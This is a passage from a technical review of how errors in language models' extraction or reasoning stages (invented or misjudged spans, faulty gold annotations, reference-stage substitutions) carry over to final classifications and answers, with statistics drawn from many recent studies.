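| GPT-5.4 | Veterinary texts | 20% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Veterinary texts | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Medical guidelines | 44.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Medical guidelines | 55.2% | 31.0% |

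The two rows for GPT-5.4 show how much the result depends on the test. It failed the exact-match test far more often on the veterinary texts, but most of those failures disappear once ellipses are allowed. The high rates for the two small models at the bottom may include genuine quotations, because the guideline test rejects a quotation if the model attributes it to the wrong section. Small models don't always do badly. GPT-5-mini, which is not in the table, failed the looser test less than 1% of the time.

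Quoting a guideline to support an answer differs from marking every condition in a clinical note, but both require accurate copying. A strong recent model will probably invent few spans, but it makes sense to measure the rate before using a small model to save money.

### Real text, wrong judgment

A model that copies text exactly can still choose the wrong words or give them the wrong category. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, measured this by asking models whether an interview excerpt contained a particular grammatical feature of African American English, such as leaving out a form of "to be" ("she fun"). A model that answered yes had to quote the words that showed the feature. They tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the latter with and without reasoning. A single linguist supplied the gold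 annotations.

When a model wrongly reported a feature, about 96% of the time it had quoted real words from the transcript but misjudged them. For example, models quoted "we was" as a case of a missing "to be", although it illustrates a different feature, a singular verb with a plural subject. In the other 4% or so of cases (77 spans), the quotation was not in the transcript. Most of these were loose renderings of real speech, often combining several turns of the conversation.

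These misjudgments were frequent. With the researchers' own prompt, 49% to 74% of the "yes" answers were right, averaged over the five features, although the models found at least 92% of the excerpts that contained a feature. Some right answers also came with the wrong evidence. When the feature was a missing "to be", 8% to 41% of the quotations behind correct answers came from outside the turn the linguist marked, depending on the model and prompt.

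The constrained method of Štulc and Drchal stops a model from inventing text, but the model can still assign the wrong label. With Gemma 4 31B, the method reached a soft F1 of 94.6 out of 100 on names in news reports but a hard F1 of 84.7, so the model lost about 10 points by putting names in the wrong category. In marking translation errors, soft F1 was 34.0 and hard F1 was 14.0. When the models correctly located an error that human annotators had called minor, they labelled it "major" 72% of the time.

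Preventing the models from inventing text did not make them more accurate overall. The prompt that lost 8.5% of its spans beat the constrained method on four of the six datasets and roughly equalled it on the other two. Štulc and Drchal attribute this to tagging, which requires the model to decide at every candidate whether to open a tag as it copies the text. It opens too many tags. It also marks too much text. On the legal questions, its answers averaged 138 characters, against 63 in the gold annotations.

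In two studies that counted error types, many of the errors involved text that was in the source. Zhan and colleagues found that wrong categories made up 38.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors in extracting names, and that none of its errors were names absent from the text. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of construction-accident reports, text that was in the report but matched nothing the annotators had marked accounted for 43% to 53% of some models' errors. In SEER, however, Llama 3.1 8B invented 15.2% of its spans, so the rate of invented spans depends on the task and the set-up as well as on the model.

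Capable models, at least, therefore now misjudge real text more often than they invent text. It is less certain that mislabelling, which means giving a correct span the wrong category, is the most common error. De Timmerman and colleagues count mislabelled spans together with spans that the model should not have marked, and the evidence on the strongest models comes from quotation rather than span labelling.

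Genuine quotations can still leave out something important. Claude Opus 5 attached a matching quotation to 98% of its claims about the medical guidelines, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims. In one example, Claude wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation mentioned the aspirin and not the 12 weeks. A language model judged the support, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues had it search the guideline sections again for the missing evidence, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85%. So the evidence was usually available, but Claude had quoted too little of it.

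Longer inputs make choosing the right spans harder. In SEER, the best F1 fell from 0.67 on single sentences to 0.41 on five-sentence passages, mainly because the passages included neutral sentences and models found emotion in up to half of them. Models can also miss more spans when inputs are longer. When Štulc and Drchal joined 64 sentences into one input, with more than a hundred names on average, the prompt that asks for a list of spans recovered as few as 17.6% of the gold spans in one of their multilingual tests.

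### When the gold annotation is wrong

All these rates, except those from string matching, assume that the gold annotations are right. Kasner and colleagues compared six language models with human annotators on three tasks: finding errors in short texts generated from data such as weather forecasts, finding translation errors, and identifying propaganda techniques. The table gives the best hard F1 on each task and the same model's soft F1.

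| Task | Model | Hard F1 | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in texts generated from data | o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Translation errors | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Propaganda techniques | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.14 | 0.34 |

These scores are low, but people also disagree on such tasks. When the researchers annotated 12 of the texts generated from data, their average F1 with one another was 0.44. The gap between hard and soft F1 is widest for propaganda, which has 18 categories that can be confused with one another.

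The researchers checked samples of annotations by hand to find out who was right. For the texts generated from data, they examined 108 annotations by models and 108 by paid crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test.

| Verdict | Models | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partly correct | 14 | 4 |
| Right passage, wrong category | 13 | 17 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |

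The models did about as well as the crowdworkers, and newer models would probably do better. The sample contained equal numbers of model annotations from each category, so it over-represents rare categories and does not give the natural error rate. Even so, comparing model annotations with human ones can be very misleading. Across this task and the propaganda task, the model annotations that the researchers judged correct had a character overlap with the human annotations of only 24% when the category had to match, and 51% when it did not.

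Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, found signs of the same problem on a larger scale. They combined six datasets in which people had marked unsupported or false passages in machine-written text, and asked GPT-5-mini to find those passages. It missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked passages entirely. Huang and Lane then had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, explain each miss, and it attributed 64% of them to human labelling errors.

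If GPT-5.4 was right, about 1,600 of the gold spans, or 16% of the total, should not have been annotated, and the detector's true miss rate was about 11% rather than 25%. But no person checked these verdicts, and Huang and Lane treat them as approximate. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as the detector and may make the same mistakes. It judged only spans the detector had missed, where faulty annotations are probably more common, so the 64% is not an error rate for gold annotations in general.

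Faulty gold annotations also distort the measures of propagation. If the gold annotation is wrong and the model's extraction is right, the evaluator records an extraction error. If the final label is also right, the evaluator wrongly counts the text as a recovery. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, the recovery rate was 210 out of 300, or 70%. Suppose 50 of the 300 extractions counted as wrong were actually right, and 45 of those 50 led to the right label. The true recovery rate is then 165 out of 250, or 66%. A substitution experiment on those 50 texts would replace correct extractions with the faulty gold annotations, which could turn some of the 45 correct labels into errors.

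## Whether wrong extractions and wrong final labels occur together

Measuring the association between wrong extractions and wrong final labels requires checking the extracted spans by hand and counting the texts labeled correctly despite a flawed span. No published study of text classification seems to report this count. The peer-review benchmark CoCoReviewBench reports something fairly close, a recovery rate of 52.5% after a faulty first step.

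Many researchers instead start with the wrong final labels and look back for an earlier mistake. In the example of 1,000 texts, they would find that 90 of the 160 wrong labels (56%) came after a wrong extraction. They could not find that only 90 of the 300 wrong extractions (30%) were followed by a wrong label, because their sample would leave out the 210 wrong extractions followed by a correct one.

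### Text classification

The second stage cannot recover from a first-stage error if it has no way to reject what it receives. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) describes such a case. A language model sorts uses of the English verb "consider" in two tasks. In Task 1, it decides whether a sentence uses the verb to evaluate something, as in "I consider him a friend", or in another sense, as in "consider the options". In Task 2, it identifies the grammatical variant in each evaluative sentence, such as the one with "as" ("I consider him as a friend"). The researchers checked 1,428 sentences that had reached Task 2.

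| Task 1 | Sentences | Wrong final label | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,419 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Wrong | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The nine sentences in the bottom row were not evaluative, so no variant could be correct for them. They account for three quarters of the final errors. Difficulty cannot explain this link, because the labels are wrong by definition once these sentences pass Task 1. But a perfect Task 1 would have improved the results by only 0.6 percentage points, because the error was rare. The count leaves out evaluative sentences that Task 1 wrongly discarded, but the model made that mistake less often. The task was also unusually easy. The model classified the "as" variant perfectly, probably because the word indicates the answer.

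A pipeline can recover from a wrong extraction more easily when its second stage combines several pieces of information. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) describes a system that removes strongly stereotyping sentences from language model training data. Qwen 2.5 7B flags possible stereotypes among sentences that mention a social group. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then fills in a list of linguistic indicators for each flagged sentence, and a fixed formula turns the indicators into a score between 0 and 1. The system removes every sentence that scores above a threshold.

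The list is a revised version of one from Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*. Their example sentence is "Women can't drive in the rain". The indicators record, among other things, that it names a whole group rather than an individual and that it describes a lasting characteristic rather than a single event. The formula is linear:

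score = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the value of an indicator, each w is its weight, and c is a constant. If the model gets one indicator wrong, the score shifts by that indicator's weight times the size of the error, and the decision changes only if the shift moves the score across the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.69 and an error adds 0.10. A sentence that should score 0.50 scores 0.60 and stays in the dataset, but one that should score 0.65 scores 0.75 and is wrongly removed. Two errors that shift the score in opposite directions can also cancel out.

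Sentences near the threshold are the most vulnerable to extraction errors, and the formula probably agrees least with human judgment on them. Wrong indicators and wrong decisions could therefore occur together partly because the sentences are difficult, even though the formula never receives the sentences.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the system on 134 sentences from news, web pages and Wikipedia, choosing sentences on which existing detectors agreed to varying degrees. The flagging step alone classified 68.7% of them correctly. Adding the indicators and the score raised this to 79.9% at the threshold that worked best on those sentences. On 237 simpler benchmark sentences, accuracy was almost the same without the extra stage (93.4%) as with it (93.1%).

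The system still produced many false positives. Görge and colleagues name three causes: misclassified indicators, the imperfect match between the score and human judgment, and context that the models misinterpret, such as a sentence that denies a stereotype. They do not report how many false positives each cause accounts for, compare sentences with correct indicators to those with incorrect ones, or control for sentence difficulty. Their evidence supports the claim that extraction errors contribute to wrong labels, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

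The models tested in the earlier paper were generally good at extracting the words that name the group, but sometimes struggled to assess the behaviour or characteristic attributed to it. The paper's scheme also omits indicators for irony and negation, because Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid wanted to keep the annotation objective. A sentence that denies a stereotype could therefore get a high score even if every indicator were extracted correctly.

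Errors can also coincide when no output passes from one system to the other. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* has an example from the tagging of names. The researchers trained a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, on a language model's labels and then ran both models on separate test texts. The smaller model never received the language model's labels for those texts. Many of its errors nevertheless fell in the same places:

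| Error by the smaller model | Share that fell where the language model had also erred |
|---|---|
| Boundary error | 81.1% |
| Omitted span | 78.9% |
| Span that should not be there | 63.4% |
| Wrong category | 55.1% |

The researchers conclude that the smaller model learned many of these mistakes, especially omissions and boundary errors, from its training labels. That is plausible, but some passages are hard for any model, and the table can't show which errors came from the labels and which from the difficulty of the text. A second tagger trained on human labels would help, because any errors it shared with the language model could not come from training on that model's labels. The two calls of a two-stage prompt usually go to the same model, so they could easily share errors even if the second call ignored the extraction.

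The way evaluators mark errors can increase the overlap between wrong extractions and wrong final labels. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) used OpenAI's model o3 to check responses to clinical text tasks for hallucinations, omissions and incomplete reasoning. o3 was given the correct answer and the full response, including its final answer. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of medical experts, but an evaluator who knows the final answer is wrong may look harder for faults in the reasoning, and may miss the same faults when the answer is right. A study of propagation should have someone mark the extractions without seeing the final labels.

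### Reasoning and answers

The correlations are much stronger in a study of multimodal chain-of-thought models, which write out their reasoning about a picture before they answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) asked such models to describe pictures in detail and measured hallucination separately in the reasoning and in the answer. Their measure, CHAIR, is based on objects that the text mentions but the picture does not contain. Across samples, the two hallucination rates had a correlation above 0.96. Most of this analysis used one fairly small model, R1-Onevision-7B.

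Such a high figure is less surprising than it looks, because the answer describes the same picture as the reasoning and can largely repeat it. A cluttered or blurry picture will also tend to produce false objects in both, and Ma and colleagues did not hold picture difficulty constant in this comparison. Matching rates do not show that the same false objects appear in both, since the reasoning could mention a nonexistent dog and the answer a nonexistent chair.

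They offer a second piece of evidence for a causal link, based on attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier parts of its input and output. While the model wrote its answer, less than 4% of the attention they measured went to the image, and nearly all the rest went to the reasoning. The answer therefore probably relied on the reasoning, but this does not show that correct reasoning would have led to a correct answer.

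The hallucination rate was also about five times higher in associative segments of the reasoning, where the model drew connections rather than describing what was in the picture, than in ordinary segments. GPT-5 labelled the segments, and three annotators checked the labels. A two-stage prompt that asks only for quotations gives a model less opportunity to make such associations than one that also asks for explanations.

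In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced false claims through the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025. They asked it about RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet protocols, so they could check its claims against a known source. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions with a consistent result. They then used GPT-4o-mini, under human supervision, to split the reasoning into claims and label whether later reasoning accepted, corrected or rejected each false one.

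| Questions | Final answers | Source of the false claims | False claims per response | Accepted | Corrected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 "why" questions | Right | The model | 0.73 | 74% | 16% | 11% |
| 439 questions about facts such as dates | Wrong | The model | 6.73 | 46% | 42% | 13% |
| 484 "why" questions containing false statements | Wrong | The model | 5.25 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
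| The same 484 questions | Wrong | The question | 2.95 | 26% | 29% | 45% |

In the top row, all five answers to every question were right. In the other rows, at least four of the five were wrong. An answer to a question containing three false statements counts as wrong if it did not correct all three.

Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained far more false claims, but the model accepted a larger share of its false claims when its answers were right (74%) than when it got a factual question wrong (46%). At 0.73 false claims per correct response, that is about one accepted false claim for every two correct responses, and the model reached the right answer despite them. This estimate is uncertain because another part of the same analysis gives 0.25 false claims per correct response.

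Partial correction was often not enough. On the factual questions, the model corrected or rejected more than half of its false claims but still accepted about three per response. A clinical pipeline could similarly fail if it corrected an invented entry for hypertension but kept a wrong one for diabetes. Counting accepted and rejected errors does not show whether the model caught the errors that affected the final answer.

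The comparison did not control for question difficulty. The correctly answered questions required explanations, while the factual questions required details that are hard to remember. One factual question was which document RFC 3866 had made obsolete. DeepSeek-R1 described RFC 3866 as a document about email headers and concluded that it had made nothing obsolete. RFC 3866 is actually about language tags in directory services. The false description may have led to the false answer, but the model had evidently learned little about RFC 3866, which could explain both errors.

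The bottom two rows compare errors from different sources within the same responses. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 56% of its own false claims but only 26% of those that came from the question. This might mean that a model checks outside information more strictly than its own. However, the false claims it produced were necessarily plausible to it, whereas Lu and colleagues wrote the others into the questions without knowing whether they would be.

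These figures also come from questions grouped by their final answers. Of the 863 questions with false statements, Lu and colleagues classed 484 as failures and 92 as successes, in which all five answers corrected every false statement. They dropped the other 287, on which the model's performance was mixed. The sample therefore leaves out many of the cases in which an early error changes the answer only some of the time.

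### Agents and chains of models

Finding the responsible error is harder when a system takes many steps. *AgentHallu* contains 693 runs by AI agents, averaging 7.6 steps, on tasks that include mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. The final answer was wrong in 443 of them. *AgentHallu* defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. The strict definition of propagation uses the same comparison, but the annotators did not rerun the agent and had to judge what would have happened.

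Before discussion, the ten annotators agreed on whether the answer was wrong in 98.9% of runs, but on which step was responsible in only 77.9%. Agreement on the step ranged from 69.2% for general assistant tasks to 85.4% for tool use. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled on a single verdict for each run. They were checking steps that language models had suggested, so they might have agreed less without those suggestions.

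Models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 13 that the developers tested, found the responsible step in 41.1% of the failed runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it received the run one step at a time, but this used more than three times as many tokens. It was also less accurate on long runs. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

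Locating an error in a two-stage prompt should be easier, since there are only two stages to choose from. The developers excluded runs with only one or two steps, along with runs on which four language models all gave the same verdict. The remaining cases are harder than average, so the scores are weak evidence about ordinary pipelines. Still, the annotators' disagreement about which step caused a failure suggests that any estimate of propagation based on reading transcripts could depend on who reads them.

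*AgentHallu* cannot measure recovery from false intermediate claims, because it counts a run as hallucinated only if the final answer is wrong. If an agent made a false claim in step two and corrected it in step five, its run would be among the 250 successful ones, where the annotators did not look for steps responsible for hallucinations. The paper does not compare runs with right and wrong intermediate steps, so it has no such comparison to control for difficulty.

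In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured how errors change along a chain of models. Two or three models wrote in turn about a topic such as photosynthesis or black holes. Each model after the first received the original prompt and everything the earlier models had written. The researchers split each response into claims, compared the claims with reference facts, added a language model's judgment, and averaged the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1. Their amplification factor is the last model's score divided by the first model's, so a value below 1 means hallucination fell.

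| Chain | Runs | Score of first response | Score of last response | Amplification factor | Factual accuracy, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 250 | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.84 | 0.795 to 0.790 |
| Three models | 250 | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.64 | 0.789 to 0.769 |

This factor compares two responses on the same topic, so the topic's difficulty cannot explain the drop. Unlike the ratio in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, it does not depend on an altered input.

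The choice of models can explain part of the fall in hallucination, however. GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, since GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first responses and Llama's equals the score for third responses. Hallucination could therefore have fallen because Llama hallucinates less on this measure. In a separate test of different orders, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last in a chain of three, depending on the order of the other two. Its average in first place was 0.418. GPT-5.3 thus did better when it could build on the other models' responses, and the improvement of 0.08 to 0.09 is a little over half of the 0.15 fall in the table.

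Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between one response and the next to track how they changed. The next model corrected 35.2% of the claims, made another 19.4% less wrong, left 21.3% unchanged, and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases it spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim. A small remainder changed in meaning.

These deletions help explain why factual accuracy fell slightly while the hallucination score improved. A model can lower its hallucination score by leaving out doubtful claims, some of which will be true. That may be acceptable in an essay on black holes, but it could be harmful in a classification pipeline. If a reviewing model deletes a true span because it looks doubtful, the omission can make the final label wrong.

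## What happens when outside annotations replace the model's own

A substitution experiment replaces the model's own spans with correct ones. Ideally, people would supply the correct spans, the second stage would be a prompt, and the evaluator would count the labels that changed in each direction. Text classification studies that meet all three conditions are hard to find.

How to interpret an improvement in the final classifications depends on who supplied the annotations. Human annotations come closest to showing how much perfect extraction would help. Annotations from a specialist model contain errors, so they show how much a developer could gain by switching to that model. Annotations written or selected by someone who knew the final answer may exaggerate the gain.

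### Entities marked by people

The closest test with human annotations is in *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Vasile, Apostol and colleagues, 2026). The test used a standard set of English sentences, each with two marked words or phrases (the entities) and a label for the relation between them. In "The storm caused a flood", for example, the entities would be "storm" and "flood" and the label would be cause and effect. The possible labels are nine relations and "other".

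In one setting, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, received the marked sentence and chose the relation. In the other, the researchers removed the marks, and the model had to write both entities and the relation in one response. The table shows how often the relation was right on the 2,717 test sentences.

| Version of the model | Entities marked by people | Model finds the entities | Difference |
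|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 68.7% | 56.3% | 12.4 points |
| Instructions and five examples | 68.6% | 59.5% | 9.1 points |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 86.8% | 81.6% | 5.2 points |

Extraction errors probably don't account for all of the 12.4-point difference. The marks also show which pair of entities the annotators had in mind, and a sentence can contain several pairs with different relations. The second setting also requires a more complicated output format, and Vasile and colleagues think that examples helped there mainly by showing the format. The two scores may also differ in how they account for the direction of a relation. With fine-tuning, the model learned both the format and the annotators' conventions, and the difference fell by more than half.

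The scores also give a range for the recovery rate. With instructions only, the model got the relation right in 56.3% of sentences, but got the relation and both entities right in only 32.4%. So in 23.9% of sentences, it chose the right relation although at least one entity did not match the annotation. It found at least one correct entity in 45.7% of sentences, so it found both in 32.4% to 45.7%. At least one entity was wrong in the remaining 54.3% to 67.6%, and the model recovered in 35% to 44% of those sentences. When both entities were right, the relation was right at least 71% of the time.

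Many of these recoveries may be trivial. If the annotators marked "flood" and the model returned "a sudden flood", the relation is no harder to identify. Some of the others may be lucky matches, since the model could relate the wrong two entities and still give the right label.

Translation errors suggest that the human marks don't have to be perfect. Vasile and colleagues had Claude Haiku translate the sentences into Romanian with the marks in place, and one of them checked 100 translations. They found errors involving a marked entity in 26, including nine with a mark on the wrong word and 14 with an entity left in English. Yet accuracy with marked entities was only 2.6 points lower in Romanian than in English. The model still had the whole sentence, so it could often work out the relation anyway.

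### Spans from a specialist model

*Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete set of substitutions, but with a trained classifier as the second stage instead of a prompt. Each text is a short, self-contradictory passage in the style of a company filing. For instance, it might require safety certification for all frontline staff and later make the training voluntary for some of them. The task is to classify the inconsistency as one of 11 types, such as numerical, temporal or policy-related.

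A small model trained for the purpose extracts the two conflicting claims, and the classifier then receives the passage and both claims. Kumar and colleagues trained the classifier with reference spans and tested it on 1,782 passages, with either the extracted spans or the reference spans.

| Second stage | Extracted spans | Reference spans | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose text encoder | 53.2% | 60.9% | 7.7 points |
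| Encoder trained on the passages | 63.3% | 65.3% | 2.0 points |
| Encoder trained on passages and spans together | 63.5% | 67.4% | 3.9 points |

An encoder is a model that turns text into numbers for a classifier to use. Without any spans, accuracy was 27.1% with the general-purpose encoder and 61.9% with the one trained on the passages. Correct spans helped most where the second stage could get little from the passage itself. A strong language model that still has the source text is more like the trained encoder, so its gain from correct spans might also be small. Kumar and colleagues tested a prompted GPT-5.4 only without spans, and it scored 61.3%.

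The gain of 2.0 points is small given how often the extracted spans differed from the reference. Only 37% matched it exactly, and for the first of the two claims only 34% did. At least one span therefore differed in roughly two thirds of the passages, yet the classifier must have chosen the right type for more than 40% of those passages. Most of the differences were evidently harmless, as one would expect when a span is a few words too long or too short.

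The classifier did use the spans. Its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 51.5% with random spans of the right length from the same passage, and to 50.2% with spans chosen to contain distinctive but irrelevant words. Both are well below the 61.9% it reached with the passage alone. The content of the reference spans therefore mattered, unlike in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, where replacing a wrong fact with a different wrong fact helped about as much as replacing it with the correct one. But the classifier had only seen relevant spans in training, so it had no chance to learn to ignore bad ones. A prompted model might discount irrelevant spans more easily.

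The more the second stage relies on the spans, the more its accuracy depends on whether they are correct. Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of combining the passage with the spans, using the same weaker extractor for both. When they averaged the spans into a separate input, accuracy was 62.1% with extracted spans and 65.3% with reference spans. When the model processed the passage and spans as one sequence, accuracy was 60.7% with extracted spans and 67.1% with reference spans. The second method was better with reference spans, but with extracted spans it did worse than a classifier given no spans.

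They also repeated the main test after putting all versions of each original passage on the same side of the split between training and test data. In this test, the extracted spans brought no net benefit. They changed 119 of 1,813 labels, correcting 30, making 30 wrong, and switching the other 59 from one wrong type to another. Reference spans gave 37 more correct labels than the passage alone, again a gain of 2.0 points.

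A language model planted an inconsistency of a chosen type in each passage, and an automatic step then quoted the two conflicting claims as the reference spans. No person wrote or checked these spans. They therefore point to the planted change, whereas a human annotator of a real filing would have to find the inconsistency. Real filings are also much longer, and their conflicting claims may be many pages apart, so extraction could matter more there.

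*Edinburgh Clinical NLP at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (2024) describes a system built for a competition on finding and correcting errors in clinical notes. A large language model had trouble locating the errors, so the researchers trained smaller models to predict the erroneous span and added the prediction to the prompt as a hint. Their end-to-end system improved on every measure, but the hint did not help when the prompt asked for long step-by-step reasoning.

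Long reasoning may have given the model more opportunity to form its own view of the note and disregard the hint. The models that Somov and colleagues later tested often disregarded edited checklists in a similar way. The hints came from a trained model and were sometimes wrong, and disregarding a wrong hint is useful. The overall improvement combines the benefit of correct hints with the harm from wrong ones, so it is weak evidence of how the same model would have done with human annotations.

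### Replacing stages of medical reasoning

The largest gains appear in *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 7,031 medical-image questions from four existing datasets. Yang and colleagues tested 11 models that accept both images and text, and had each answer in three labelled stages: describing the image, recalling relevant medical knowledge, and combining the two to reach an answer.

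For example, one question is about a brain scan in which fluid appears bright. The first stage is the observation that the fluid is bright. The second is the knowledge that fluid is bright in T2-weighted MRI scans and dark in T1-weighted ones. The third is the conclusion that the scan is T2-weighted.

Each question comes with a reference version of all three stages. Yang and colleagues replaced the model's own stages with these in three ways:

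- To replace the visual stage, they supplied the reference description of the image, and the model wrote the knowledge, the reasoning and the answer.
- To replace the knowledge stage, they kept the model's own description and supplied the reference knowledge, and the model wrote the reasoning and the answer.
- To replace both, they supplied the reference description and the reference knowledge, and the model wrote only the reasoning and the answer.

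According to the paper's formulas, the model still had the image in every case. The table gives the 11 models' average accuracy with their own stage outputs and the change, in percentage points, after each replacement.

| Question set | Own stages | Visual stage replaced | Knowledge stage replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 71.9% | +15.5 | +4.6 | +20.0 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 65.2% | +12.7 | +12.3 | +22.1 |
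| MedFrameQA (several images per question) | 61.0% | +13.2 | +15.7 | +24.7 |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 42.6% | +13.8 | +33.4 | +43.4 |

Which stage is more useful to replace depends on the questions. On the radiology questions, the models mostly needed a better description of the image, while on the expert-level questions they mostly needed medical knowledge. The visual stage is the closer parallel to text classification because it records what is in the input, whereas the knowledge stage adds facts that the input does not contain.

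Yang and colleagues also found that the reference description corrected 73% of the wrong answers on the radiology questions, while the reference knowledge corrected 29%. On the expert-level questions, the reference description corrected 42% of the wrong answers but made 22% of the right ones wrong. The reference knowledge corrected 64% of the wrong answers and made 10% of the right ones wrong.

Chance could explain much of why a fifth of the right answers became wrong when a correct description replaced the model's own. Several models scored only about 25% on the expert-level questions, and the paper's example of such a question has five options, so many of their right answers may have been lucky guesses. The models also ran with a setting that makes the output vary from run to run, so a guess that was right the first time could easily be wrong the second time, whatever description the model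 received. Yang and colleagues do not report a rerun with the model's own stages to measure this random variation.

Such a rerun would also have tested the change of format. The models originally wrote all three stages in one response, but after a replacement they received a new prompt with some of the stages already filled in. On the expert-level questions, MedGemma-4B's accuracy rose by 24.7 points with the reference knowledge but only 8.6 points when it also received the reference description. Yang and colleagues attribute its poor results partly to frequent failed or incomplete responses after a replacement. The prompt for replacing the knowledge stage, as printed in the paper, also includes a sentence identifying the knowledge as the reference version. If the models received that sentence, it could have led them to rely on the knowledge more than they would in an ordinary pipeline.

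Errors in the first stage were common but often did not lead to a wrong answer. On the radiology questions, Qwen3-VL-32B's description contained a false or unsupported finding 47.8% of the time, as judged by a language model, but only 21.4% of its final answers were wrong. Even if every wrong answer followed a faulty description, the model must have answered correctly after at least 55% of its faulty descriptions. Using the reference description instead raised its accuracy by 11.0 points, less than a quarter of the rate of faulty descriptions. A description covers the whole image, so many false findings will have nothing to do with the question.

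Final answers can improve even when the intermediate stages get worse. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on reference stages from the training data of the two simpler sets. When they trained it only on the knowledge stage, its accuracy on the pathology questions rose from 72.7% to 75.6%, but the share of faulty descriptions also rose from 34.7% to 44.8%, and the share of faulty knowledge from 14.2% to 15.3%. Training on all three stages improved both the answers and the intermediate stages, with accuracy reaching 78.8% and faulty descriptions falling to 27.6%.

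### References that give away the answer

The gains in *ClinHallu* may be overstated because of how the reference stages were produced. The language model Qwen3.5-Plus wrote them from the image and the question, and Qwen3.5-27B then discarded any set of stages that did not support the correct answer.

This filter makes the references more reliable, but it also selects notes that lead to the right answer. The reference writer had the question and wrote its own answer in the same response, so it could include mainly the facts that decide the answer. Its instructions prohibited mentioning the question or making a diagnosis while describing the image. The filter checked that all the stages were present and supported the answer, but did not separately check whether the description followed those rules or whether every finding in it was true. Two people with medical backgrounds reviewed the automatic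 judge's verdicts on a tenth of the benchmark and mostly agreed with them, but this review did not cover the references.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the references can contain. The question is which of five muscles caused a young athlete's hip injury. In the reference description, a small detached piece of bone lies next to a named part of the pelvis. The reference knowledge lists where each of the five muscles attaches, and one of them attaches at exactly that place. The model only needs to match the two references to answer.

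On its own, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a false fracture in the thigh bone and got this question wrong. With the reference knowledge alone, it still reasoned from the false fracture and gave the same wrong answer. With a reference image description as well, it answered correctly. The false description seems to have caused the error here, or at least kept the model from correcting it. But the example shows that the references supply most of what the model needs to answer, and a radiologist who described the image without knowing the question might have written something less useful for answering it.

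The overall results fit this suspicion. After both replacements, average accuracy on the four sets rose from 43–72% to 86–92%. On the expert-level questions, Qwen3.5-4B, one of the smallest models, rose from 43.8% to 94.1%, well above the 85.0% that Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the 11 models, achieved with its own stages. Such gains would be expected if the references nearly determine the answer, but also if seeing and remembering were the only hard parts of these questions, so the accuracy figures alone can't separate the two explanations.

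On the expert-level questions, the models' own descriptions contained a fault 61% of the time, on average. When the reference knowledge replaced their own, the models kept those descriptions but answered 76% of the questions correctly. They therefore answered at least 37% of the questions correctly despite a faulty description. Perhaps the faults were irrelevant or the models used the image directly, but the reference knowledge may also have pointed to the answer regardless of what the image showed.

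The filter also limits the benchmark mostly to questions that Qwen3.5-Plus could handle. If the model failed to reach the right answer, its notes would not support that answer and the question would normally drop out. Of the 11 tested models, 7 are also from the Qwen family, so references in a familiar style might be easier for them to use.

Gold spans contain only words from the input, so their wording is less likely to leak the answer, but the choice of spans can still leak it. An annotator who knows that a patient has diabetes may mark a mention of high blood sugar and skip ten other test results, and a second-stage model could infer the label from that choice. To prevent this, annotators should mark every span the instructions call for before they learn the final label.

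### Correct spans and invented codes

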